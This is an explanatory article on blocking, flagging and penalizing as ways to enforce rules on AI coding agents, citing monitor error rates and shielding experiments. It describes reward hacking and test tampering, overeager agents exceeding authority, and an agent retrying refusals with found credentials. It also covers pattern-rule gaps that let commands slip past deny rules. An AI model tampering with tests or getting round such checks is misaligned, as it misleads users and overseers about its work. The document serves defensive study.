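# Blocking, flagging and penalizing as ways to enforce rules on AI agents

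## What blocking, flagging and penalizing each do

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or calling other software. Most agents today are language models with access to tools. The people who run an agent nearly always want to forbid some of the things it could do with those tools, and they usually start by putting these rules in its instructions. Instructions influence what the model attempts, but it can still break them, so developers add other mechanisms to enforce the rules.

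Blocking an action stops it before it takes effect. Flagging an action marks it for human review, either before or after it runs. Penalizing happens during training, when developers adjust a model according to a numerical score called the reward. They lower the reward whenever they find the forbidden behavior, which makes the model less likely to repeat it.

Blocking, flagging and penalizing differ most in when they act. Blocking and flagging each deal with a single action by an agent already in use, without changing the model. Penalizing changes how the model will behave in future, but it does not stop any action while the agent is working.

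### An agent that overwrites its tests

Programmers check their code with tests, short programs that run a piece of the code and compare the result with the correct one. Suppose a shop's invoicing program should add 20% tax to orders from abroad but adds none, so two of its forty tests fail. A programmer tells a coding agent to make the failing tests pass without changing the test files. The agent edits the tax function and runs the tests, but the same two fail. It then asks to edit the test file so that a test expecting a total of 120 would instead expect 100, the total the faulty code returns. If the edit goes through, all forty tests will pass, but the shop will still undercharge its customers.

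Some real coding agents cheat on tests. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, quote a developer whose assistant "just casually deleted my test file" instead of fixing the bug. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes current agents that write the expected answers into their code or tamper with the tests, sometimes against explicit instructions.

This behavior is called reward hacking, which means getting a high reward through a flaw in how developers score a task, without doing the task. The score measures only whether the code passes tests, which are a stand-in for whether it works. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes a training set-up in which developers take a real bug and its fix from a public code repository, restore the project to an earlier state, and reward the agent if its repaired version passes tests that the original fix passes.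 Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Verification Horizon* that passing such tests does not confirm that the agent arrived at its repair by legitimate means.

Agents can also cheat tests in subtler ways than overwriting them. Zhong and colleagues found that some agents redefined the comparison operator so that any two values counted as equal. Others wrote code that counted how often a test had called it and changed its answer accordingly, and others special-cased the tests. In the invoice example, an agent could special-case the test without changing the test file by adding a line to the tax function that returns 120 for the exact order in the test. The function would still return the wrong total for every other order.

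### Detectors and their errors

Blocking, flagging and penalizing all depend on a detector, which is anything used to decide whether an action breaks a rule. A detector can be a fixed pattern, such as "any edit to a file in the tests folder", or a classifier, which is a model trained to sort actions into permitted and prohibited. It can also be a second language model that reads what the agent did and decides whether it broke a rule, or a probe, which is a small classifier that takes the agent's internal activations as input.

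Test tampering can be detected in several ways. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) combined language-model judges with a check for edits to test files, a set of extra tests that the agent never saw, and human review. The check for edits catches the overwritten total of 120 but misses the special-cased tax function. The unseen tests would probably expose the special-casing because they involve other orders, but they work only once the agent has finished, which is too late to block the tampering.

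Many detectors produce a score instead of a yes or no, and the developer picks a threshold above which the system treats an action as prohibited. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also causes more false alarms. The counts below, invented for illustration, show one detector at one threshold over 10,000 actions.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited actions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
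| Permitted actions | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of prohibited actions that the detector catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of permitted actions that it wrongly marks as prohibited, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 90 of 288, or about 31%. Some developers count misses instead of catches. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, on the automatic permission mode of its coding agent, uses the false negative rate, the share of dangerous actions that a classifier lets through. The detector in the table has a false negative rate of 10%.

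Precision falls as violations become rarer, even if the detector stays the same. With 10 prohibited actions among the 10,000 instead of 100, the same detector would catch 9 of them and raise about 200 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. A reviewer checking each alarm would spend nearly all their time on harmless actions.

### What a block does

A language model only produces text. To edit a file, it produces a structured request that names a tool and describes the edit. A surrounding program reads the request, carries it out, and passes the result back to the model as more text. A block is a check in that program that can stop the request before the file is changed.

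In Claude Code, for example, users can write rules that allow an action, deny it, or make the program ask first. The program checks deny rules first, and Anthropic notes in the documentation that the program, not the model, enforces the rules. A prompt can change what the agent attempts without changing what the program permits. A deny rule for edits in the tests folder would cover the invoice case.

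Under such a rule, the test file keeps its correct total of 120, and the agent receives a refusal instead of a confirmation. Two tests still fail, so the task is unfinished. The agent may go back and fix the tax function, or report that it is stuck. It may also look for another way to change the test file, or special-case the tests in a file it is allowed to edit.

Blocking the overwrite doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds to text. The refusal stays in the session's text, so it can influence what the agent does later in that session. A new session the next day starts with the same weights but without that text, so the agent is as likely to try the overwrite as it was before.

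### What a flag does: approval and logging

Flagging an action can mean either holding it until a person decides whether to approve it, or letting it run at once and logging it so that a person can review it later, though they may not.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers who build agents, describes how approval works. When the agent requests a sensitive action, the software records an interruption instead of executing the action. It saves the state of the run and passes the pending request to the developer's application. After someone approves or rejects the request, the same run can resume where it stopped, even if the decision takes a day.

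In the invoice case, the programmer would see the proposed change from 120 to 100 and hopefully reject it. The result then resembles a block, except that a person made the decision instead of a rule. In Claude Code, the person can attach a comment to the rejection, which Anthropic passes to the model as the reason, and the agent carries on working. A comment such as "The tax function is wrong, not the test" is more useful to the agent than a bare refusal. But the programmer might also have good grounds to approve the change, for example, if the government abolished the tax last week and the test is out of date. The programmer can take that into account, unlike a fixed pattern on the tests folder. However, the task stops until someone answers, and the answer is less reliable if that person doesn't review the change carefully.

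With logging, the edit runs, all forty tests pass, the agent reports success, and the system records the edit. Claude Code can export a record of each permission decision, showing the time, the tool, whether the request went ahead, and whether a person or an automatic setting decided. The record omits the details of the command unless an administrator turns them on. A plain log records every action in the same way, so a flag is needed to bring this edit to someone's attention among thousands of others.

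Whether logging is enough depends largely on what the reviewer can still undo. Programmers normally use version control, which stores earlier versions of every file, so a reviewer who finds the altered test the next morning can restore it in seconds. Invoices that the shop sent overnight are harder to take back.

Neither arrangement changes the model's weights, so approving or rejecting the edit does not teach the model whether overwriting tests is acceptable, at least beyond the current session.

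### What a penalty does

Penalties work through reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and feedback. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes it as a loop. The agent observes the state, meaning the current situation, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is a number. Nobody shows the agent the correct action, so it has to learn by trial which actions lead to high rewards, and a reward may arrive long after the action that led to it.

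An agent's policy here means its rule for choosing actions, not a company's written policy. It is written π(a | s), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over a whole run, often with later rewards counting somewhat less than earlier ones.

For the coding agent, the state is the programmer's instruction plus the files and test results the agent has seen so far. An action is an edit or a command. The environment is a copy of the project on an isolated computer, and the reward might be 1 if all forty tests pass at the end and 0 if they don't. The policy is the language model.

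Policy gradient methods are a common way to do the adjusting. The agent attempts the same task many times, and the training program compares the reward of each attempt with the average. It then shifts the weights a little, so that actions from above-average attempts become more probable and actions from below-average attempts less so. In symbols, for one action:

change in θ = α × (R − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

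Here θ stands for the weights, α is a small step size, R is the reward for the attempt and b is the average reward. The last term is the direction in which moving the weights makes the action more probable. The weights move in that direction if R is above b and in the opposite direction if R is below b.

In a made-up example, the agent attempts the invoice task 100 times. It tries an honest repair in 90 attempts and succeeds in 45. In the other 10 it overwrites the tests and gets full reward every time. The overall average reward is 0.55. Overwriting scores 0.45 above that, so it becomes more probable. Honest repair averages 0.5, slightly below the overall average, so it becomes less probable. The formula has no term for cheating. As *Coding or Cheating?* explains, training reinforces a behavior that satisfies the reward but violates its intent just as it would reinforce a real solution.

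Suppose the developers run a detector over the attempts and deduct 1 from the reward whenever it finds an overwritten test. If it finds all ten overwriting attempts, their rewards drop to 0 and the average falls to 0.45. Overwriting now earns 0.45 less than the average and honest repair earns 0.05 more, so the same procedure pushes the policy toward repairing the tax function.

The penalty lowered the reward after each of the ten overwrites but prevented none of them. Each time, the edit ran, the tests passed and the bug remained. The penalty also applies only during training, because there is no reward to reduce when the shop's programmer uses the finished model. If the model still occasionally overwrites a test, the edit goes through unless somebody has also set up a block or an approval step.

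### When deployment records become training data

Whether a model's deployment also serves as training depends on what the company does with its records. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor, a code editor company, collects users' interactions with its coding model, turns them into rewards, and can release a version with new weights as often as every five hours.

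In an arrangement like that, a refused edit to a test file could become a training example within the day. Its effect would then depend on how developers score it. If they count the refused attempt as a failure, the block becomes a delayed penalty. If they discard the attempt, the model gets no direct signal from it. The same applies to a rejected approval or a flagged log entry. A block itself changes no weights, but anyone who relies on that fact needs to know whether the record of the block will be used in training.

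### Four points of comparison

Blocking, flagging and penalizing can be compared on four consequences that go beyond the single edit: learning, concealment, false positives and auditability.

A block doesn't make the model less likely to try overwriting tests again, so the block has to work every time. A penalty can weaken that tendency, but the model may learn something narrower or broader than the rule. It could learn to repair the code, or it could learn to avoid test files altogether, even when a programmer asks for new tests.

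Concealment means continuing a prohibited behavior in a form that the detector misses. Penalties can encourage it. If the detector checks only the test files, an attempt that special-cases the tax function keeps its full reward, and training will favor that attempt over an honest one that fails. After a block, an agent may also try a different route within the session, but success there does not change the weights. Logging gives the agent no feedback, so it does not encourage concealment unless the logs are later used in training.

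The harm a false positive does depends on the response. Suppose the programmer asks the agent to add a test for a new tax rate, and this triggers an alarm because the pattern matches every change in the tests folder. A block stops work that the programmer wanted. An approval request interrupts someone briefly, and a log entry adds a line to read. A penalty lowers the reward for honest work, so the model may write fewer tests. An alarm threshold that suits logging may therefore be far too low for blocking or penalizing.

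Auditability is how much an outsider can reconstruct afterwards. An auditor of the invoice project would want to know what the agent attempted, what took effect and who allowed it. The auditor can learn this from blocks and approvals if the software keeps refused requests as well as accepted ones, and a log of completed actions shows what changed. The records of a penalty are in the developer's training records, which the shop will probably never see. Anyone who checks only the test files in the shop's records can't tell whether an agent has stopped cheating or switched to special-casing.

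## Blocking an action before it runs

A developer can stop an agent from doing something by removing the capability, writing a fixed rule against it, or having a classifier judge each proposed action. Removing the capability is the most rigid option, since no wording of a request gets around a missing password. A classifier is the least rigid, because its answer depends on the conversation. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* splits the risk of running an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Removing a capability limits the damage, even from failures nobody foresaw. A classifier makes failures less likely, but any action it misses runs with all the agent's access.

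### Removing the capability

A sandbox is a restricted environment that the operating system enforces around a program. Claude Code can run shell commands, lines of text that start programs on the user's computer, inside a sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the user sets which files and network addresses the commands can reach, and the same limits apply to any process the commands start. InfoQ (2026) reports that, by default, commands can write inside the project's folder but have no network access. If a command in the shop's project tries to upload the customer list, the connection fails whether or not a detector recognizes the upload.

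Withholding credentials also blocks actions before they run. An agent that never receives the password to the shop's live database can't log in and delete orders. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that a user, an attacker or a model that finds an unexpected route can't leak credentials from a sandbox they never entered.

A sandbox stops useful actions as readily as harmful ones. An agent without network access can't download a software library that the project needs. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. But users have fewer commands to approve. Anthropic counted 84% fewer permission prompts after adding the sandbox, according to InfoQ.

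A sandbox also restricts only the tools that run inside it. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not the agent's file-editing tools or its connections to outside services. Set-up mistakes can weaken a sandbox too. InfoQ (2026) also reported that Anthropic audited 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models reached the public internet, partly because network routing was misconfigured.

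### Fixed deny rules

A deny rule, like the one for the tests folder, blocks every request that matches a pattern. The same request is always treated the same way, however persuasive the messages around it are. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, deny the most dangerous commands, such as the recursive delete, which removes a folder and everything inside it. In Claude Code, deny rules apply in every mode, even the one that otherwise lets the agent act without checks.

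A pattern can miss an action it was meant to block because it matches the text of a request, not its effect. Anthropic's configuration guide gives the example of a rule for commands that begin with "git push", which uploads code. If an option comes between the two words, the command still uploads the code but no longer matches the rule.

*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) describes a research group that wanted the compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable program, to read a protected file that the agent could not. Blocking every program from reading the file made the build fail. An exception for the compiler let the build succeed, but the agent could then run the compiler itself and read what it printed. The paper concludes that matching a command's text does not control which files a program opens, and that a rule naming a file can't specify which program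 is reading it.

The invoice project has the same gap. A deny rule on edits to the tests folder stops the agent's editing tool, but a script that the agent runs could still change the files there. A sandbox that makes the folder read-only would stop the script but not the editing tool, which runs outside the sandbox. The programmer therefore needs both the deny rule and the sandbox.

### How Claude Code's automatic mode decides

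Sandboxes and patterns can't take account of what the user asked for. Deleting a branch (a separate line of work in version control) is routine if the user named it, but may be a serious mistake if the user only said "clean up old branches" and the agent chose which ones to delete from the company's shared copy. A classifier can distinguish these cases because it reads the conversation along with the command.

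Anthropic built auto mode, Claude Code's automatic permission mode, around such a classifier. The company logs incidents in which its agents went too far. One agent deleted shared branches after misinterpreting an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and another tried to alter a live database. Anthropic calls these actions overeager because the agent was trying to finish the user's task but went beyond what the user had authorized. The company made auto mode the default for most subscribers in August, after a study in which auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did by hand (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

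According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the program first checks each action against the user's own rules, and a matching allow or deny rule usually decides immediately whether the action runs. Auto mode suspends any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that covers every Python script, because the riskiest commands could otherwise bypass the classifier.

The program then approves read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder without consulting the classifier. Anthropic exempts these edits because people can review them through version control and because checking each one would slow down routine work. Auto mode would therefore allow the change to the invoice test from 120 to 100, unless the programmer had added a deny rule for the tests folder.

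Everything else, mainly shell commands and network requests, goes to the classifier, which is itself a language model (Claude Sonnet 5 by default). The model first acts as a fast filter, answering yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to err toward blocking. If the action passes the filter, it runs. Otherwise, the model reads the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower check seldom runs.

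The classifier's input contains the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also leaves out what the tools returned, because an attacker can plant instructions in a file or web page. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. With only the tool calls, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that the user had plainly requested. Under the chosen design, though, the classifier can't determine whether an agent that cancels "job abc123" found that name by searching the user's jobs or made it up.

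The classifier decides using rules written in ordinary language, which Anthropic divides into soft and hard denies. Soft denies cover actions such as force-pushing, which overwrites a project's shared history. The user can lift a soft deny by asking for the exact action, as in "force-push this branch". A request like "clean up the repo" is too vague. A hard deny applies whatever the user says. The built-in one forbids sending private code or secrets to outsiders, and organizations can add their own. To get past a hard deny, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

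Even a hard deny depends on the classifier recognizing the action. For anything that must never run, Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule, which the program applies before the classifier runs. The same advice applies to limits a user sets in conversation. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier will block pushes, but the limit can disappear if the program later shortens the conversation and drops that message.

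When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason, usually the name of the rule, and an instruction to find a safer path without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the program goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the pending action, auto mode resumes.

In an unattended run, there may be nobody to ask. Under the March 2026 design, the program ended such a run when it reached the limit. In the current version, the action stays blocked but the agent keeps working.

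### Measured errors

Anthropic's engineering post from March 2026 includes error rates for the fast filter and for the full process on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Number of actions | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Filter and slower check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
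| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check cuts false positives about twentyfold, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the filter had stopped, so the miss rates rise.

The 17% miss rate is the figure closest to everyday use, but it comes from only 52 actions, of which the classifier missed about nine. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because Anthropic took it from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

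Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the classifier had recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then retested with attacks it had not shared with Anthropic. The revised classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across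 the shared and unshared attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The result on unseen attacks is more convincing, since Anthropic could have tuned the classifier to the attacks Apollo shared. Anthropic warns that the 7% is not an estimate for ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points. The post has no figure for how the changes affected false positives.

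Trajectory Labs tested auto mode against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. Even without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so the test is a poor measure of how much protection the classifier adds.

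### When dangerous actions are rare

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 10 are dangerous. At Anthropic's March rates, the classifier would catch 83% of the dangerous calls, or about 8, and block 0.4% of the other 9,990, or about 40. About 8 of its 48 blocks (17%) would be correct, and about 2 dangerous calls would run. The fast filter alone would catch about 9 of the 10 dangerous calls, but it would also block around 850 harmless ones, so roughly one block in 90 would be correct.

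Forty mistaken blocks are tolerable if each one causes little disruption. Anthropic notes that a false positive usually leads to a single retry, because the agent reads the refusal and finds another way to do the work. If every block ended the session, a 0.4% rate would be a serious problem for long tasks. The 0.4% is also an average, and the errors probably cluster. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about a company's systems. A team whose servers are not on the list of trusted destinations could get the same false alarm many times a day until somebody adds them.

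The number of blocks is a poor measure of how well a classifier works. Gusto, a software company, found a denial in roughly 10% of its session transcripts, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But a classifier with a 0.4% chance of wrongly blocking each harmless call would also block something in about 10% of sessions with 26 such calls. Gusto would have to read a sample of the blocks to find out whether they were justified. One of its engineers said that the blocks he had seen made sense.

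### Why a stress test found 81% missed

Ji, Li and colleagues found much higher error rates in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026). They gave Claude Code 128 routine tasks, such as deleting old files or cancelling jobs on a shared computer. Each task had a clear purpose, but the instructions didn't specify exactly what the agent could touch. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared each one with a reference answer.

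According to counts reproduced in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode failed to block 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81.0%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions (19.8%).

Part of the gap comes from actions that never reached the classifier. Of the 253 actions, 93 were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode approves without review. The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 misses were such edits and that the classifier misjudged the other 64. The miss rate on the file-deletion tasks was 92.9%, because when the usual command was unavailable, agents often edited a file that recorded the system's state instead. These edits had the same effect as the command but were not checked.

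Skipped actions can't fully explain these results, because the classifier still missed 70.3% of the violations and blocked 31.9% of the permitted actions among the 160 it did review. The large share of violations doesn't explain the miss rate either, because that rate is calculated only from violations. The large share does increase the proportion of blocks that were correct, which was 55% (27 of 49), compared with 17% in the example of rare dangerous actions.

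A retest published in November 2026 points to a better explanation. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of three coding agents. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 violations and blocked 19 of 52 permitted actions. The checker in OpenAI's Codex missed 78 of 84 violations, and the one in Qwen Code missed 28 of 35. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 violations broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete outdated files for a range of tickets. Under the reference answer, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention this limit.

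The researchers then added the missing rule to each request and had the checkers judge the same actions again. A typical rule let the agent delete only files in the development area that belonged to a named person and a named component. Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and its false-block rate fell from 42% to 2%. (The starting rates differ from those in the original run because the classifier's verdicts vary between runs.) The high error rates therefore arose mostly because the classifier lacked information, and much less because it failed to apply rules it had.

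Using a stronger model as the classifier reduced misses but increased false blocks. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's classifier with Claude Opus 5.5, the number of actions wrongly allowed fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But the new model refused to answer any of the 197 requests for the slower check, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, the number wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134.

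Leaving out tool results matters more once the rules are explicit. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the result of an earlier search. When the researchers ran nine models through a common test procedure, the models missed 60% of forbidden cancellations if they had the rules but no tool results. Adding the results cut this to 4%. Anthropic withholds tool results from its classifier to keep out planted instructions, so the classifier loses some accuracy on this kind of command.

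The agents also behaved better when they had the rules. Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the rules in the requests, and no agent proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. None of the checkers did as well, but the researchers had written the rules from the reference answers, so the rules were complete. Ordinary users will leave gaps, and the study did not test partial or mistaken rules.

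Anthropic's 17% comes from real actions that someone had already recognized as excessive. The 81% comes from tasks that Ji and colleagues made ambiguous on purpose, and it includes actions that auto mode never sends to the classifier. A company whose agents work on shared systems with unwritten ownership rules should probably expect a figure closer to 81%, at least until it writes those rules down.

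### What an agent does after a denial

After a denial, an agent can stop and report the problem, ask for permission, find a permitted way to finish the task, or try to get the forbidden result another way.

Developers can influence what an agent does after an action is blocked. *AC4A*, a system for controlling what agents can access, has several settings for this. In one, the agent asks the user for the missing permission. In another, it suggests an alternative that avoids the protected resource, or asks how to proceed. In a third, a language model works out which permissions the task needs, but they take effect only if the user approves. *AC4A* (2026) recommends the first two as the most secure, provided the user also sets permissions by hand. Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *From Denial to Detour*, found that the wording of a denial also affects what the agent does next.

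A harmless task can lead an agent to attempt a forbidden action. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, which it treated as just another place to put the file. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

Some agents keep trying after a refusal. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested coding agents with a gate that refused destructive operations. The gate refused something in only 5 of 90 steps, but in one of these, an agent running on a DeepSeek model met seven refusals for the same operation. The agent treated the refusals as a fault to fix, and openly reported afterwards that it had tried every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file. The gate still blocked the operation.

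*Permission Denied* (2026) measured persistence on a larger scale, using restrictions that the operating system enforced. Under a strict configuration, agents met at least one block in 675 of 2,051 trials. Trials with a network block averaged 10.5 denials, compared with 1.4 for trials in which the agent lacked administrator privileges. Some network denials may come from programs that automatically retry downloads, so the count may overstate how often the agent chose to try again. On tasks that the restrictions affected, failed trials had 2.7 times as many denials as successful ones. The paper treats this only as an association, since an agent that is already failing may also hit more blocks as a result.

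Retrying a blocked action is more likely to get an agent past a classifier than past a sandbox. A credential missing from the sandbox is missing on every attempt, but a classifier can give a different result each time. When Yang and colleagues ran the same 24 violations through Claude Code's classifier three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent would succeed at least once in 43% of cases with three attempts and in about 98% with twenty. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show why auto mode hands control back to a person after three blocks in a row. They also show why an unattended run that continues past that limit needs fixed rules or a sandbox to prevent anything that must not happen.

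## What a learning agent picks up when its actions are blocked

Blocking an action doesn't change a deployed agent's weights, but during training it changes which actions run and therefore which rewards the agent learns from. Developers block actions during training because an agent learning by trial and error can do damage. For example, a self-driving car could hit a pedestrian.

Developers also want the trained agent to avoid the forbidden actions after the block is removed. In experiments on games and simulated robots, it often doesn't, and whether it does depends heavily on what the training program records when an action is blocked.

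### Shields and action masks

In reinforcement learning, a shield is a component that stops an agent's unsafe actions before they reach the environment. An action mask is a shield that sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero before the agent chooses.

Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, give the formula. Let S(s, a) be 1 if the shield permits action a in state s, and 0 if it forbids it. The masked policy is then

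π_S(a | s) = π(a | s) × S(s, a) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the total probability that the original policy gives to the permitted actions. Dividing by it makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1 again. Suppose the coding agent in the invoice project would repair the tax function with probability 0.6, overwrite the test with probability 0.2 and ask for help with probability 0.2. A mask on overwriting changes these to 0.75, 0 and 0.25. If the shield forbids every action in some state, the program uses a default policy that the developers chose in advance.

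The formula assumes that S is correct. Shperberg and colleagues warn that a mistaken shield can rule out the best action. This false positive is hard to notice during training, because the agent never tries the action and so never gathers evidence that it was worth taking.

A shield often has to act well before an accident. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, use the example of a 100-litre water tank that must not overflow. The inlet valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and, once open, has to stay open for at least three seconds. Their shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because at 94 litres another 6 could flow in before the valve can close. Calculating this limit requires at least a rough model of how the tank behaves, and Alshiekh and colleagues consider this requirement the main drawback of their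 method.

Shperberg and colleagues do without a model by letting the agent make each mistake once. The program stores the state and the action in a table, and no agent that shares the table can take that action in that state again. This works only if the same states recur and somebody can identify which action caused the accident.

### Blocking before or after the agent chooses

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put a shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, which has the same effect as a mask. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces any unsafe choice with a safe one.

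A mask gives the agent no information about the action it removes. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, show this with a policy that has four actions. The policy gives each action a score, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities. All four scores start at 1, so each action has a probability of 0.25. Suppose the agent takes the first action and receives a reward of 1. Without a mask, the policy gradient for the four scores is

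(0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25)

The score of the rewarded action rises and the other three fall. If a mask forbids the third action, the gradient becomes

(0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33)

The forbidden action's score stays at 1. After one full step in this direction, the four scores are 1.67, 0.67, 1 and 0.67. If the developers now removed the mask, the agent would choose the forbidden action about 23% of the time and each of the two permitted actions it had not tried about 16% of the time. The forbidden action is now more likely than the untried ones because training with the mask lowered their scores and left the forbidden action's score unchanged. In a neural network, the scores share weights, so a masked action's score can still drift, but nothing pushes it in the right direction.

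With a post-posed shield, the agent does choose the unsafe action, so the program has to decide what reward to record for that choice. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options:

- The program can punish the rejected choice. The agent then learns that the action is bad in that state without causing an accident, although nothing guarantees that unsafe actions will disappear from the final policy.
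- The program can give the rejected choice the reward that the substitute earned. The agent then has no reason to avoid the unsafe action, because choosing it always leads to something safe.

Under either option, Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training.

Their experiments show why developers use shields anyway. In a simulation of a car driving around a block, the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. Punishing the agent for choosing blocked actions didn't always help. In one grid world with a moving obstacle, the agent could rank up to three actions, and the shield ran the highest-ranked safe one. Only the version with three ranked actions and no punishment found the shortest route.

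Current software can apply a shield before the agent chooses an action, as a mask, or afterwards, as a post-posed shield. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, note that a post-posed shield works with any learning algorithm, whereas a mask needs an algorithm that supports masking. They also warn that correcting the agent's actions may bias what it learns.

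### Removing the shield in two-player Snake

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues removed the shield to test what agents had learned. They used a version of the computer game Snake in which two snakes move through a maze of corridors. A snake wins by eating all its own apples first or by cutting off its opponent. At each crossing, the shield calculates the probability that each corridor will lead to a collision within a set number of steps, assuming the snake plays as safely as possible afterwards, and blocks the corridors whose risk is too high.

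The agents learned by Q-learning, in which an agent estimates how much reward will follow from each action in each state and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. In a first experiment with a simple agent, the shielded version won 96 of 100 games and the unshielded version won 54. But the shield was still on during those 96 wins, so they don't measure how well the agent would have played without it.

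The later experiments trained neural networks under four arrangements. One agent had no shield, and another had a shield that only blocked actions, with a risk threshold of 1%. The other two had what Könighofer and colleagues call informed shields, with thresholds of 1% and 50%. An informed shield blocks in the same way but also gives the agent a reward of −100 for every action it blocks, even one the agent would not have chosen.

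The researchers ran all four arrangements with two reward schemes. A cautious agent earned most of its reward from apples and nothing extra for cutting off its opponent. A reckless agent earned little from apples but 100 for any win, which encouraged it to get close to the other snake.

During training, every shielded agent earned more than the unshielded one. The cautious agent did slightly worse with a 1% threshold than with a 50% one. This was because the stricter shield kept it away from apples whenever there was a small risk of a collision, which could let the other snake finish first.

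Every 10,000 training steps, the researchers paused training and had each agent play 1,000 games without a shield. The order reversed in these games, and among the cautious agents, the one trained without a shield earned clearly more and collided less. The agents trained with the block-only shield or the informed shield with the 50% threshold had learned little about safety. The strict informed shield was an exception, since penalizing every action with more than a 1% risk reduced collisions significantly.

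For the reckless agents, Könighofer and colleagues report results after the full 270,000 steps of training. Each figure comes from 1,000 games.

| Training arrangement | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Average reward without shield | Average reward with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 78.13 | 95.97 |
| Blocking only, 1% threshold | 698 | 906 | 39.06 | 93.26 |
| Informed, 1% threshold | 776 | 919 | 60.28 | 97.50 |
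| Informed, 50% threshold | 741 | 925 | 45.05 | 96.89 |

With the shield on, the four agents performed almost equally well. Without it, the agent trained without a shield won 43 fewer games, and the block-only agent won 208 fewer. The −100 penalties narrowed the gap, but both informed agents still did worse than the agent that had learned from its own collisions. Chance in the 1,000 games can't account for gaps this large. But the table has only one result per arrangement, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

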